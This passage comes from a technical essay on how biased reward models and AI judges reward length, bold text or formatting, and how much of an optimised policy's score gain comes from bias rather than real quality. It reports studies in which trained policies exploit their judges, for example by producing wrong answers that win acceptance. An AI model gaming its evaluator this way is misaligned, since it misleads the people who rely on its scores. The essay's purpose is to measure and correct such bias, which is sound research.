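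Frankel and Kartik conclude that an evaluator should give such data less weight than seems right after the fact. In the example with all parameters equal to one, an evaluator who keeps re-estimating the best weight from fresh data settles at β = 0.68. Committing in advance to β = 0.59 gives more accurate decisions because people then inflate x less.

### One habit for every prompt

The KL calculation assumes an ideal policy that adjusts its answers to each prompt separately, but a real policy generalises between prompts. Shang and colleagues derive a similar effect among answers to a single prompt. Up to a constant shared by all answers, an update changes an answer's log-probability according to both its own advantage and the advantages of other answers, weighted by how closely their internal representations match its own. If bold answers have similar representations, rewarding one makes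 the others more likely too. The same effect presumably occurs between prompts, though their proof doesn't cover that.

A toy model shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose the prompts fall into K equal groups, and each group needs a different change to improve its answers. Each group has one parameter that reweights that group's answers by quality, while a single shared parameter reweights all answers by bold text. Quality and bold text are independent and normally distributed, and training takes plain gradient steps on the average score.

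Only one prompt in K exercises a given group's quality parameter, so that parameter moves in proportion to σ_Q²/K. Every prompt exercises the bold-text parameter, which moves in proportion to bσ_F². The effect of a parameter on the average answer is again proportional to the variance, so

rise in bonus / rise in quality = K × b² × (σ_F/σ_Q)⁴.

With equal spreads and b = 0.2, the bias share is 3.8% if one change improves every answer, 50% if there are 25 separate things to learn, and 80% if there are 100. The judge and the KL divergence needed to add bold text are the same in all three cases.

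This affects speed. With a KL penalty and enough training, the policy still reaches the ideal policy, where the share is 3.8% for any K. But bold text reaches its final level K times sooner than quality does, so a developer who stops early would find mostly bold text. Without a penalty, the quality gain never catches up in this model.

The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the toy model. Some improvements in quality are also single habits, such as checking a calculation before giving the result. And AdamW's insensitivity to gradient size would weaken the shared parameter's advantage.

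### Evidence that length and style are easy to change

Prompting provides the clearest evidence, because it can change a model's answers without any training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how one extra line in the prompt affected win rates on AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, an earlier GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked it to answer "with as much detail as possible" and fell to 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers. The line asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the standard GPT-4 entry's 23.6%.

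Longer answers may have been better in some ways, so not all of this is bias. But most of it seems to come from length. After a statistical correction that estimates the win rate at equal lengths, the baseline's range shrank from 41 percentage points to 10. The correction is imperfect, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the corrected win rate of a small Llama model between 23% and 29% by changing the length it asked for. The effect of length was also limited. Asking Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, for detail raised its win rate only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

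These models and judges are old, and newer judges may reward length less. The experiment is still good evidence of how easily a policy can vary length, since one sentence changed the answers to hundreds of unrelated instructions. The leaderboard also showed signs of the muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe. When Dubois and colleagues corrected it for length, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Its answers were just over half as long as the baseline's. The models that fell furthest were mostly open models trained with human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias.

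Studies of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) show where training changes a policy. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a trained chat model write answers and checked how its base model ranked each token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens had shifted out of the base model's top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the start of "Remember", while the facts in an answer mostly came from tokens that had not shifted. But two of the three chat models had learned only from example answers, so this is mainly evidence about imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

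More recent work on reinforcement learning finds similarly concentrated changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), training on exactly checkable rewards left next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the changes occurred where the model had been unsure, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between uncertainty and change. A tenth of the tokens accounted for 70% of the total shift. *Nudging* (2024) had already found, in three model families, that base models and their chat versions disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain.

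This is what the KL formula would predict. The KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the average divergences at each of its tokens, and a change adds the least divergence where the policy already spreads its probability over several options. This is often the case when the choice is whether to start a list or add another paragraph, but also when it is between two methods of solving a problem. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared the tokens that shifted under GRPO with those that shifted under imitation training. Imitation changed presentation more, while the GRPO tokens had more to do with calculation, keeping track of constraints and making decisions. The token studies therefore support the link between spread-out probability and low divergence better than they support the claim that style in particular takes little divergence to change. They also don't measure how much length or bold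 text varies between whole answers to the same prompt, which determines how much divergence a shift in those features requires.

### What reinforcement learning picks up first

If shared habits are easier to learn, they should appear early in training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward that checked only whether the answer had a valid format. For about the first 15 updates, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose about as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers. Those updates produced about 85% of the total improvement, and the format-only model barely improved afterward.

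How much format contributed depended on the model. By the end, the format-only reward had produced 91% of the correctness reward's gain for the Qwen model, but only 44% for a Mistral model. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that its reward, based on a model's confidence rather than on correct answers, generally beat a format-only reward, so formatting doesn't account for all of the early gains.

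In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tracked its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into more interpretable components. The components that training strengthened mostly handled formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 updates. Reasoning improved later and more slowly. When they continued training for 2,000 updates, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30% to 41%.

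Du and colleagues' steering experiment bears more directly on the idea of a single shared habit. They added one fixed vector, built from the strengthened components, to the untrained model's activity. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, slightly more than the 53% reached through training. They also found a small set of components that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding those to the untrained model recovered only a little of the gain from training. So adding the same vector for every problem was enough to change the format, but not to reproduce the reasoning.

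In all of this work, though, format was either the whole reward or a condition for credit, and the right format let the grader find answers that the model could often already produce. Early formatting gains may therefore reflect how much formatting was rewarded rather than how easy it was to learn.

*GDPO* comes closer to a fair comparison, because it gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separate rewards for correctness and for staying within a length limit. The length reward rose sharply early in training. Lowering its weight made little difference until the weight reached 0.25, when the model began to exceed the limit clearly more often on a set of competition problems. The paper attributes this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. But a length limit isn't independent of correctness, since hard problems may need long answers. The experiment also doesn't separate ease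 of learning from a wide initial spread in length. To isolate ease of learning, an experiment would have to match the feature and quality on both reward and spread, then compare how fast each moved. None of these studies did that, so the factor of K in the toy model remains a guess about real training.

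## Where does the crossover fall for a given judge and policy?

For a particular judge and policy, most of the theory comes down to one ratio,

R = b²σ_F² / σ_Q²,

where both standard deviations are among the policy's answers to the same prompt. If quality and the feature are independent, the next small gain in score has a bias share of R/(1 + R), so the marginal crossover comes at R = 1. Estimating R takes three quantities: the bias weight b, the feature's spread and quality's spread. Predicting how R will change during optimisation takes two more: how much room quality has left, and whether the judge keeps paying the same bonus as the feature grows.

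### Estimating the ratio

One experiment can supply the first three. The developer draws several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, using the policy that is about to be trained, since another policy's answers may vary more or less in the feature. The judge scores every answer, and so does some measure of quality that the developer trusts more, such as expert ratings or a program's tests. The developer then fits, by least squares,

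judge's score = prompt's intercept + a × trusted quality + b × feature + error.

The separate intercept for each prompt absorbs anything that raises or lowers all the scores on that prompt. The slope a converts trusted quality into the judge's points. If the trusted measure has a standard deviation of σ_T within prompts, then σ_Q = aσ_T, and

R = b²σ_F² / (a²σ_T²).

If quality and the feature are uncorrelated, R simplifies to (r_F/r_Q)², where r_F and r_Q are the judge's within-prompt correlations with the feature and with trusted quality.

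Leaving the trusted measure out of the regression can make an unbiased judge look biased. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a similar regression to test whether judges favour their own answers. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and judged the results, and three trained people rated each answer. The judges gave higher scores to answers that were long for their prompt, but this association practically vanished once the regression included the human ratings. The longer answers may have been better, or the raters may have liked length as much as the judges did. The regression can't separate these explanations, so b measures only how much more the judge rewards the feature than the trusted measure does.

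Random error in the trusted measure makes R too large. Let κ be the measure's reliability, the fraction of its within-prompt variance that reflects real quality. The error multiplies the slope a by κ and the measure's variance by 1/κ, so the estimate of σ_Q² is κ times the true value and R is 1/κ times too large. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's α) averaged 0.28. If that is one rater's reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54, and R would come out nearly twice too large. This may be too pessimistic, since all three raters agreed 81% of the time and α is known to behave badly when most ratings are the same. Two independent ratings of each answer, T₁ and T₂, remove the problem if the feature is independent of quality, because then

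σ_Q² = Cov(S, T₁)² / Cov(T₁, T₂),

with both covariances taken within prompts.

Marks out of ten may also be unevenly spaced, so that the step from 8 to 9 is harder to earn than the step from 5 to 6. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) treats each mark as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the boundaries along with the effects of grader, model and length. The method, from the UK AI Security Institute, also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, but the paper demonstrates it only on simulated data. The hidden scale has arbitrary units, but R has no units, so a developer can calculate R directly on that scale.

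### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. A developer draws eight answers to each of 200 prompts, and both the judge and a panel of experts mark them out of ten. Within prompts, the panel's marks have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the number of bold phrases has a standard deviation of 2. The regression gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. Therefore σ_Q = 0.6, bσ_F = 0.2, and

R = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11,

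which is a bias share of 10%. Someone who forgot to convert the panel's marks into the judge's points would use 1.2 for σ_Q and get 2.7%.

If quality and bold text were both normally distributed, the share would stay at 10% and there would be no crossover. If quality is instead spread evenly up to a ceiling, and σ_Q = 0.6, the ceiling is 1.04 points above the starting average. Under ideal KL-penalised training, once λ is above about 4, the quality of the policy's answers averages 1/λ points below the ceiling, with a standard deviation of 1/λ. The average bonus rises by 0.04λ points, and its standard deviation stays at 0.2.

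The marginal crossover comes when the two standard deviations are equal, at λ = 5. Quality has then risen by 0.84 points and the bonus by 0.20, so the cumulative share is only 19%. The policy has moved 1.8 nats and uses two more bold phrases per answer. The cumulative crossover comes when the two gains are equal,

1.04 − 1/λ = 0.04λ,

which gives λ = 25. Each part has then contributed one point, and the average answer has ten more bold phrases than at the start. The policy has moved 15.5 nats. Best-of-n would need tens of millions of draws per prompt to get there.

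The cumulative crossover is roughly at

λ = (room left for quality) / (b²σ_F²).

In the pass/fail example from the earlier sections, this again gives 0.5/0.01 = 50. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the answers in the sample. A developer can find the marginal crossover without that extrapolation by repeating the experiment on later versions of the policy and watching for R to reach 1. If training divides scores by the group's standard deviation, the marginal crossover will come before R reaches 1.

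Sampling error matters too. If the judge's scores have other errors with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of b is

1 / (σ_F × √(200 × 7)) = 0.013.

Although that is small next to 0.1, the 95% interval for b runs from 0.074 to 0.126, and the cumulative crossover falls from λ = 47 at the low end of that interval to λ = 15 at the high end.

### Why only differences within a prompt count

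Adding ten points to the score of every answer on an easy prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. It doesn't change the ideal policy either, because rescaling the probabilities cancels it, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. A judge can therefore agree well with people about which prompts get good answers and still be of little use for choosing among answers to the same prompt.

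Landesberg's March 2026 study, which the section on best-of-n used to test the normal formula, measured this gap. Each prompt had two answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all 20,000 answers, which many developers would accept, but at only 0.27 within prompts. The overall correlation was higher because GPT-5's scores, like the reference scores, varied mostly between prompts (74% of their variance). GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

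The choice of answers can similarly make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain that GPT-5 captured rose from 21% to 67%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. Including such answers when estimating R would inflate σ_Q and hide the bias.

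A small pilot came closer to ordinary best-of-n by drawing all four answers from one policy, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The correlation was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts, and the judge captured 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure could easily be far off.

In the main study, the slope a was 0.18. For each point of difference between two answers' reference scores on the same prompt, GPT-5's scores differed by 0.18 points on average, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the spread of the reference scores as σ_Q without multiplying it by a would make R about 31 times too small.

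Pooling answers across prompts can also be misleading about the feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over the pooled answers, but within prompts it was 0.10 before the correction and 0.116 after. The bias would have seemed nearly gone in the pooled answers, yet it would have affected best-of-n as much as before, because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt.

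### Reading published audits

Most published audits report how often a judge prefers the version of an answer that has the feature. If a bold version and a plain version are equally good, then

win rate = Φ(b × difference in F / ν),

where ν is the standard deviation of the judge's random error in a comparison and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 89.5% that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 puts the bonus at 1.25 times ν, but leaves its size relative to σ_Q unknown. For any positive b, the win rate approaches 100% as ν shrinks, so making a judge more consistent can worsen its result in this test without changing its bias.

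For reward models, which return the same score every time, the win rate instead shows how consistent the sign of b is from answer to answer. In the same test, a reward model called OffsetBias preferred the bold version 77.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. Noise can't explain the remainder, so bold text must have left the score unchanged or lowered it on at least 22.5% of the 200 pairs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) add a human comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each feature. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time (coincidentally the same figure as for bold text) and the longer version 60.1% of the time. But people chose lists about as often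 as the reward models did, so the preference for lists, the highest of all, was mostly not a bias. The reward models disagreed with people most about vagueness and jargon, on more than half of the pairs, and disagreed on 39.4% of pairs across all features. These figures still only count verdicts and don't give the size of any bias in score points.

More recent reward models can be biased in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to about 480. They also measured the correlation between score and length among 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts.

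| Reward model | Prefers correct, concise | Prefers correct, padded | Within-prompt correlation with length | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 | 2.8% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | 0.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 | 1.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 | 0.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 | 0.8% |

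The four newer models penalised padding in mathematics, but three of them gave slightly higher scores to longer answers on general prompts. A single b for length would be wrong for these models, so a developer would need to estimate it separately for each kind of prompt. Other biases were large. When a correct answer started with an expression of uncertainty, the models preferred it to an incorrect one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

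The squared correlations come closest to what the theory needs. If length is independent of quality, each is the fraction of the score's within-prompt variance that comes from length. The bias share is higher than this fraction because it counts only the variance from length and quality, while the score's variance also includes the model's other errors. The shortcut formula gives the bias share but requires r_Q, which Fein and colleagues don't report for these answers. The judges in Landesberg's tests had within-prompt correlations with quality from about 0.23 to 0.70. With Skywork Llama's 0.134 as r_F, the bias share would be 3.5% if r_Q were 0.70 and 20% if it were 0.27. Both are below one half, which is some reassurance about length at the start of optimisation. However, an average correlation near zero could still hide a positive bias on some prompts and a negative one on others.

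A different kind of audit measures b in score points. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) have a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove a feature, then rewrite the result to reverse the change. They average the score difference between the two rewrites. They don't compare a rewrite with the original because the rewriting model also fixes typos and tidies the layout, and those changes would count towards the feature. Both rewrites have been tidied, so these side effects cancel as long as they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature. For a feature that a fraction p of answers have, the average difference is b and σ_F is √(p(1 − p)). The developer still has to measure σ_Q.

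### How sensitive the estimate is

The next table varies one assumption of the worked example at a time. The last column gives the distance from the starting policy at the cumulative crossover.

| Assumption | Bias share at the start | Marginal crossover (λ) | Cumulative crossover (λ) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 10% | 5 | 25 | 15.5 |
| b or σ_F half as large | 2.7% | 10 | 103 | 57 |
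| b or σ_F twice as large | 31% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Quality's range half as wide | 31% | 4.4 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| No bonus beyond ten bold phrases | 10% | about 5 | never | – |

Doubling b or σ_F multiplies R by four and makes the cumulative crossover come about five times sooner. For best-of-n, the number of draws needed to reach it falls from tens of millions to a few hundred. The marginal crossover moves less, because the spread in quality is shrinking quickly by then. With a noisy trusted measure, it seems quite possible to misestimate b by a factor of two, which is enough to change whether best-of-n could ever reach the crossover.

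The crossover comes earlier on easy prompts, as it did for best-of-n. In the pass/fail example, the cumulative crossover moves from λ = 50 to 10 if 90% of the starting answers pass, and to 5 if 95% pass. An average over all prompts can hide this. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 99%, the bias share at the start is 7% overall but 50% on the easy half. It would be better to calculate R separately for easy and hard prompts.

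The last row of the table assumes that answers start with four bold phrases on average and that the judge gives no extra reward for more than ten. The bonus can then rise by at most 0.6 points while quality can rise by 1.04, so the cumulative share never exceeds 37%. The marginal crossover hardly changes because few answers have more than ten bold phrases at that stage.

The developer can't find such a limit from the regression if the starting policy rarely writes more than ten bold phrases. They would have to prompt for heavily formatted answers, or add bold text by hand, and see whether the scores keep rising. To find the shape of the bonus, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict a reward model's score from length alone, without assuming the relationship is linear. That curve would also include any real quality that goes with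 length, so the fit should include trusted quality and an intercept for each prompt.

### Features that cost quality

Real features may do harm, although the worked example treats its feature as harmless. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. People mildly disliked the features, so the features probably lower quality a little.

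Suppose that each unit of the feature lowers quality by c points, and let Q₀ be the quality an answer would have without that loss. The score is then

S = Q₀ + (b − c)F.

The judge's score reflects the loss of quality, but the bonus for the feature more than offsets it. As λ increases, the feature rises at the rate (b − c)σ_F². The bonus therefore grows at the rate b(b − c)σ_F², and the quality lost to the feature grows at the rate c(b − c)σ_F².

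Setting c = 0.02 in the worked example moves the crossovers only slightly later, to λ = 5.1 for the marginal one and λ = 26 for the cumulative one, because the feature now rises more slowly. But quality now peaks and then falls, as it did under best-of-n with a harmful feature, instead of levelling off. It peaks at λ = 12.5, 0.88 points above its starting value. By λ = 50, when answers have 16 more bold phrases, it is only 0.70 points above, and it would return to its starting value at about λ = 160.

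For a given b, the rate of loss c(b − c)σ_F² is largest when c is half of b, so the features that reduce quality the most per unit are not the most damaging. If c is larger than b, the feature lowers the score and selection makes it rarer.

A developer can estimate c by comparing two of the methods above. The regression holds quality fixed, so it measures b. Reber and colleagues rewrite an answer to add the feature, which also changes its quality, so their method measures b − c. If the regression gives 0.10 points per bold phrase and rewriting gives 0.08, each phrase lowers quality by about 0.02 points.

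## Do language models show the bias taking over?

When experimenters select answers or train models with a biased judge, the feature it rewards nearly always becomes more common. This is weak evidence about the bias share, because a feature can spread quickly and still add almost nothing to the score. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain an odd word, the judge adds 0.1 points for it, and training makes the word three times as common. The bonus then raises the average score by 0.0002 points. If the total gain is one point, the word accounts for 0.02% of it.

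A drop in quality is also hard to interpret on its own. GPT-5 captured only a small fraction of the possible gain in Landesberg's tests, but this may not be because of bias. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, GPT-5 captured 21% when it scored each answer and 61% when it compared the two directly. Much of the loss therefore came from tied scores.

Measuring the bias share requires the total rise in the judge's score and a way to work out how much of it came from bias. Few studies have both. In the two whose figures allow a direct calculation, length or the judge's errors accounted for between 44% and all of the rise. However, these judges were far more biased than those in the worked examples, and neither study tracked the share closely enough to locate a crossover.

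### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Human ratings are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then used each smaller model as the judge in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the results with the gold model.

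The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for its gain are

d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that differ between judges and between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They warn that the second curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every judge, so the advantage of larger judges came mainly from a smaller β.

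If quality and error were independent and normal, β would be close to zero for best-of-n, because quality would grow almost in proportion to d. The βd term therefore measures how far these judges depart from the simplest model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 100 draws, the gold score would return to its starting level at about five million draws. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

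The best-of-n curve also gives a rough estimate of how much of the judge's gain comes from its errors. Suppose the judge's score rises along the straight line αd, so that it keeps pace with the gold score at first. The judge's errors then account for βd² of the gain, a cumulative share of βd/α. That share reaches one half at d = α/(2β), exactly where the gold score peaks. The marginal share, meaning the errors' share of each further small gain, is 2βd/α, so it reaches one half at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at 100 draws, the marginal share would reach one half at about six draws. Both shares would reach one half sooner if the judge's score rose faster than the gold score from the beginning.

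This is only an approximation, since Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory curve for the judges' scores, though the scores eventually grew roughly in line with d. The calculation also covers all of the small judges' errors, and the experiment did not track length or any other single feature. Nor could the experiment detect a bias in the gold model itself. If the gold model scored long answers higher for their length, the small judges would have learned that bias from its labels, and it would have counted as quality.

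Reinforcement learning behaved less like the ideal policy than the theory suggests. In the pass/fail example, ideal training and best-of-n split the gain almost identically at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO is based on, and it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Much of that divergence probably came from changes that affected neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty raised the judge's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in their set-up it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

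They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold model's score was almost the same size. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the judge any faster, at least at these sizes.

Later work has mostly studied the height of the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and scored them with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain. More data clearly brings diminishing returns, though.

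*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that the peak depends on the sizes of both the policy and the judge. Its fit uses six coefficients for 16 configurations, and the same evaluator that measured the peaks also chose the checkpoints. The paper omits its earlier curves against KL divergence because the processing behind them could not be fully reconstructed. The peak alone doesn't show how the judge's gain was divided before that point.

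A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports similar declines for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. It also says that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods. That claim is too strong, because quality never falls when quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed.

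### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Real improvement is easier to separate from the judge's errors when the judge and the test of quality use the same units. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses judges that see a question and an answer, but no answer key, and either accept or reject the answer. A hidden check determines whether the answer is right. If the acceptance rate rises more than accuracy, the difference comes from the judge's errors.

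In the best-of-n experiment, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 0.20 higher than the fraction that passed the tests. With the judge's choice from 16, it was 0.588 higher. Acceptance rose from about 0.47 to 0.88, while the fraction that passed rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, so about 95% of the gain in acceptance came from the judge's errors. A Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters did better on the same programs, but its acceptance rate for the selected ones still exceeded the fraction that passed by 0.378.

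Zhou also trained policies on their own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them, and trained with DPO to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. After two rounds, its acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202, so the whole gain in acceptance came from wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. This control makes it fairly clear that the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation.

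Length doesn't explain the result, because the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. Other judges also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge.

However, these judges had a large bias. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer could earn the full score, so the policy could raise its score without becoming more accurate. Only wrong answers can exploit the judge, so a more accurate policy has fewer chances to do so, unlike in the pass/fail example, where the bonus matters most once nearly every answer passes. The gap between score and accuracy can never exceed one minus the accuracy.

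Zhou's other results fit that limit. The main experiment kept accuracy low by not letting the policy reason before answering. When the policies could reason step by step, they started at 0.76 to 0.88 accuracy, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13.

The outcome also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma policy, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two. A single training run is therefore poor evidence of whether a policy will learn to exploit a judge's weakness.

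### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, come closest to measuring the share of one named feature, answer length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks, each with its own reward model. The tasks were WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences). Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

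They then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared each band's average score before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the gain at fixed length. The rest of the gain comes from the shift towards longer answers. On WebGPT the score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 at fixed length, so the shift accounted for 98% of the gain.

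They also trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which lowers the optimisation strength λ from 25 to 8.3. (In their paper, λ is the penalty coefficient instead.) The table gives the share of the gain that came from longer answers. The last column is the normal model's prediction.

| Task | Length's share, λ = 8.3 | Length's share, λ = 25 | Within-prompt correlation of score and length | Predicted share |
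|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 85% | 98% | 0.72 | 52% |
| Stack | 44% | 47% | 0.55 | 30% |
| RLCD | 81% | 73% | 0.67 | 45% |

On two of the three tasks, length accounted for a larger share of the gain under stronger optimisation. On WebGPT, the run at λ = 25 gained 0.62 points more than the run at λ = 8.3, and length accounted for about 100% of the difference. On RLCD, length accounted for about 58% of the extra gain, which lowered its share of the total. This is weak evidence that length's share grows with optimisation, because each task had only two separate runs and no error bars. The percentages are also rough, because average scores elsewhere in the paper imply different total gains. For WebGPT, they imply 0.70 points instead of 0.82 at λ = 25, and 0.39 instead of 0.20 at λ = 8.3.

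The prediction in the last column is the squared correlation between score and length. If the two are jointly normal among answers to one prompt, ideal training raises average length by λ × Cov(S, F), and each extra unit of length is associated with a score Cov(S, F)/σ_F² points higher. The product of these is the score gain associated with length. Dividing it by the total gain, λσ_S², gives the squared correlation for any λ.

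The formula ranks the three tasks correctly, but the measured shares are all much higher than it predicts. At λ = 8.3, the ratio of the gain from length to the rest of the gain was about twice the predicted ratio on Stack and five times the predicted ratio on the other two tasks. The toy model of shared habits would produce this kind of excess, but so would limited room for other improvements, so the excess isn't enough to tell which mechanism was at work.

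A simpler explanation for Stack's low share is that, as Singhal and colleagues point out, the starting policy's answers there were already close to the length limit, so length had little room to grow. On WebGPT and Stack at λ = 25, few length bands contained answers from both the starting policy and the trained one, so the 98% depends on a small part of the data. The run at λ = 8.3 changed length less and probably gives the more reliable figure.

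Length's share of the gain also only approximates the bias's share. It can overstate the bias because longer answers may contain more useful information, and the method attributes all of that improvement to length. It can also understate the bias, since the method counts the effect of any other bias, such as a taste for a confident tone, as gain at fixed length.

Another of their experiments suggests that some of the length gain was real. They replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated human raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With ordinary reward-model training, the rates were 58%, 58% and 63%. The policy may have learned little beyond length from the reward models, or the simulated raters may have favored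 length as much as the reward models did.

But length alone did not make the raters prefer an answer. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting policy on WebGPT, the raters preferred it only 48% of the time, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy's. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive.

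These shares probably don't apply to newer judges. For each of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the same formula attributes less than 3% of the gain to length. Even if actual training multiplied the ratio by five, as it did on WebGPT, length would account for only about an eighth of the gain. Other features could still account for a larger share.

A figure measured before training can also become outdated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward model's reliance on a feature depends on the answers used to measure it, and training changes those answers. None of the 30 published works they examined on reducing judge biases reported enough to tell whether a method had removed a bias, shifted the policy towards another one, or lowered quality. A study would have to measure true quality and several features on the trained policy's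 own answers to tell, and the bias share requires the same measurements.

A correlation with the training score cannot replace such a split, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily rising score, whether or not it contributes to the rise. In the mathematics training by Du and colleagues, for example, the activity of an internal component that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the training score.

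### Agreement with mistaken users

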